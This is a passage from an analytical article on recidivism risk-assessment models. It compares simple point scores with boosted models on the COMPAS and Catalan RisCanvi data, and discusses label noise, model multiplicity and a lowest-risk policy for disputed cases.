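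Rudin also counts more than five-line scores as simple models. She includes anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as an optimised tree or an additive model with a curve for each input. She excludes CART trees and regressions in which risk changes in a straight line with age, and writes that she knows of no criminal-justice model for which a straight line would be appropriate. This makes her position easier to defend on the Kentucky data, where the model with curves came close to boosting and the three-point score did not. But she also writes that complex neural networks haven't made much progress on noisy problems "because they can't". That goes further than the theorems, which show when a simple model will be nearly as accurate as a complex one but don't show that a complex one can never be more accurate.

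### Whether better records would separate the models

Some of the noise in criminal-justice data comes from things nobody knows on the day of release. Semenova and colleagues give the example of whether a person will find a new job. Other noise comes from information missing from the records or from errors in them, and better records would remove it. The lowest achievable error would then fall, fewer models would be near-best, and a flexible model might find patterns that can't be detected in the current data.

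Errors in the recorded outcomes can shrink the measured gap between two models without favouring either. Suppose a random forest would be right 80% of the time about who really commits a new crime, and a point score 75% of the time. If 20% of the recorded outcomes are wrong at random, their measured accuracies are 68% and 65%, a gap of three points instead of five. Real errors aren't random, though, so they can also create a gap. A flexible model could appear more accurate just because it had learned where the police patrol.

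In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object to using such files as benchmarks. They argue that pretrial risk-assessment data contain many measurement biases and errors, and that researchers who test new algorithms on them wrongly treat the recorded outcomes as the truth. They were criticizing research on fair algorithms, which often uses the ProPublica file because earlier papers did. The objection also applies to comparisons of accuracy, because a tie on that file shows only that two methods reproduce its records equally well.

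The ProPublica file has a known error of this kind. Barenstein found 998 surplus reoffenders, about 31% of everyone the file counts as reoffending. If they were spread evenly among the reoffenders, removing them would change a group with 60 new arrests among 100 people to one with about 42 among 82. The lowest possible error rate for that group would rise from 40% to 49%, barely better than a coin toss. For a group with 30 arrests among 100 people, it would fall from 30% to 23%. These changes roughly cancel in the overall accuracy, but the file is misleading about which people are hard to predict.

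A fair test of this rival explanation would need richer inputs and carefully checked outcomes. Data from a study of Catalan prisons come closer to that than the American data do.

### RisCanvi: similar accuracy on better records

RisCanvi is a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to inform decisions on parole and prison conditions. It is a logistic regression on 43 facts that staff assess, of which 20 are fixed, such as age at first offence, and 23 can change, such as education. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) rebuilt its training data from 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi was trained on.

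Singh and Castillo put much of their effort into labeling the outcome, a return to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. Because courts are slow, some people go back to prison for a crime that predates their first term, and counting every return would mislabel them as reoffenders. The researchers wrote an algorithm that applies the legal rules, had specialists at the justice department check samples, and corrected it until its labels agreed with the specialists' judgments. It then matched the official labels for all releases from 2010 to 2015.

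The study trained SLIM point scores, constrained so that a worse value on any factor could never lower the predicted risk, and compared them with CatBoost, a boosting program that an outside audit had recommended to replace RisCanvi. The test set was the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly, so flagging nobody scores 50%.

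| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi today | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| SLIM score | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest-risk policy | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

CatBoost and SLIM tie on balanced accuracy, since the 0.7-point difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. CatBoost led by 2.3 points on the training data, so most of what it learned beyond SLIM's point score didn't carry over to new people. This counts against the idea that better records would reveal a clear advantage for black boxes, but doesn't rule it out. The 43 facts take only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, which leaves a flexible model little detail to work with, and a return to prison still depends on whether the police caught the person.

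RisCanvi itself looks poor mainly because it flags so few people. A lower cut-off would probably have closed some of the distance.

### How often equally accurate scores disagree

Models with about the same accuracy could still treat many people differently. Semenova and colleagues proved an upper limit on how often near-best models can disagree on average. For models within one percentage point of the best model's accuracy, the limit is 47% of people when the best model is wrong 33% of the time and 8% when it is wrong 2% of the time.

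Singh and Castillo measured how often similarly accurate scores disagree. Starting from ten SLIM solutions, they searched for other scores whose training error was at most one point higher and whose error rates were as even as possible across groups by age, sex and nationality. They found 78 scores, which often put very different weights on the same facts. Two of them picked at random gave a person the same prediction 91% of the time. If each misclassified about 35% of people, as the SLIM scores did, and their errors were independent, they would agree only about 54% of the time.

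All 78 scores gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people. For the rest, about 560 of the 1,881 released in 2019, the prediction depended on which score the prison adopted. Most of these people were close to the cut-off, where either prediction is about as likely to be right, so the scores can give different predictions for them and still be equally accurate.

The 91% figure may be somewhat high. Earlier studies that Singh and Castillo cite found much more disagreement on benchmark data, including COMPAS. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, on fairness and on the direction of each weight, left fewer scores to choose from. Their search also missed some near-best scores, which might give different answers for some of the people on whom all 78 agreed. All 78 are point scores, so the study doesn't show how often a point score and a boosted model would disagree.

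For the disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the 78 scores assigns, and so flagging someone only if all 78 would. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. They also argue that prisoners can't see the formula, so they have little chance of contesting their score, even when an equally good one would have rated them lower.

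Compared with a single SLIM score, the policy would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people among the 2019 releases and missed about 77 more who reoffended. Its balanced accuracy was slightly higher, and it also beat averaging the scores or picking one at random. Some of the gain probably did not come from combining scores. For releases after 2014, the training data included only people who had reoffended, because five years had not yet passed for the others. As a result, about 55% of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29% of the test set. Scores trained on such data flag too many people, so any method that flags fewer will look better, and one score with a higher cut-off might have done as well.

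The policy also becomes more lenient as the number of scores grows, because adding a score can lower a person's risk but never raise it. A prison service would have to set in advance how many scores to search for and how much worse than the best score they could be. Otherwise, who counts as high-risk would depend on how long the computer search ran.
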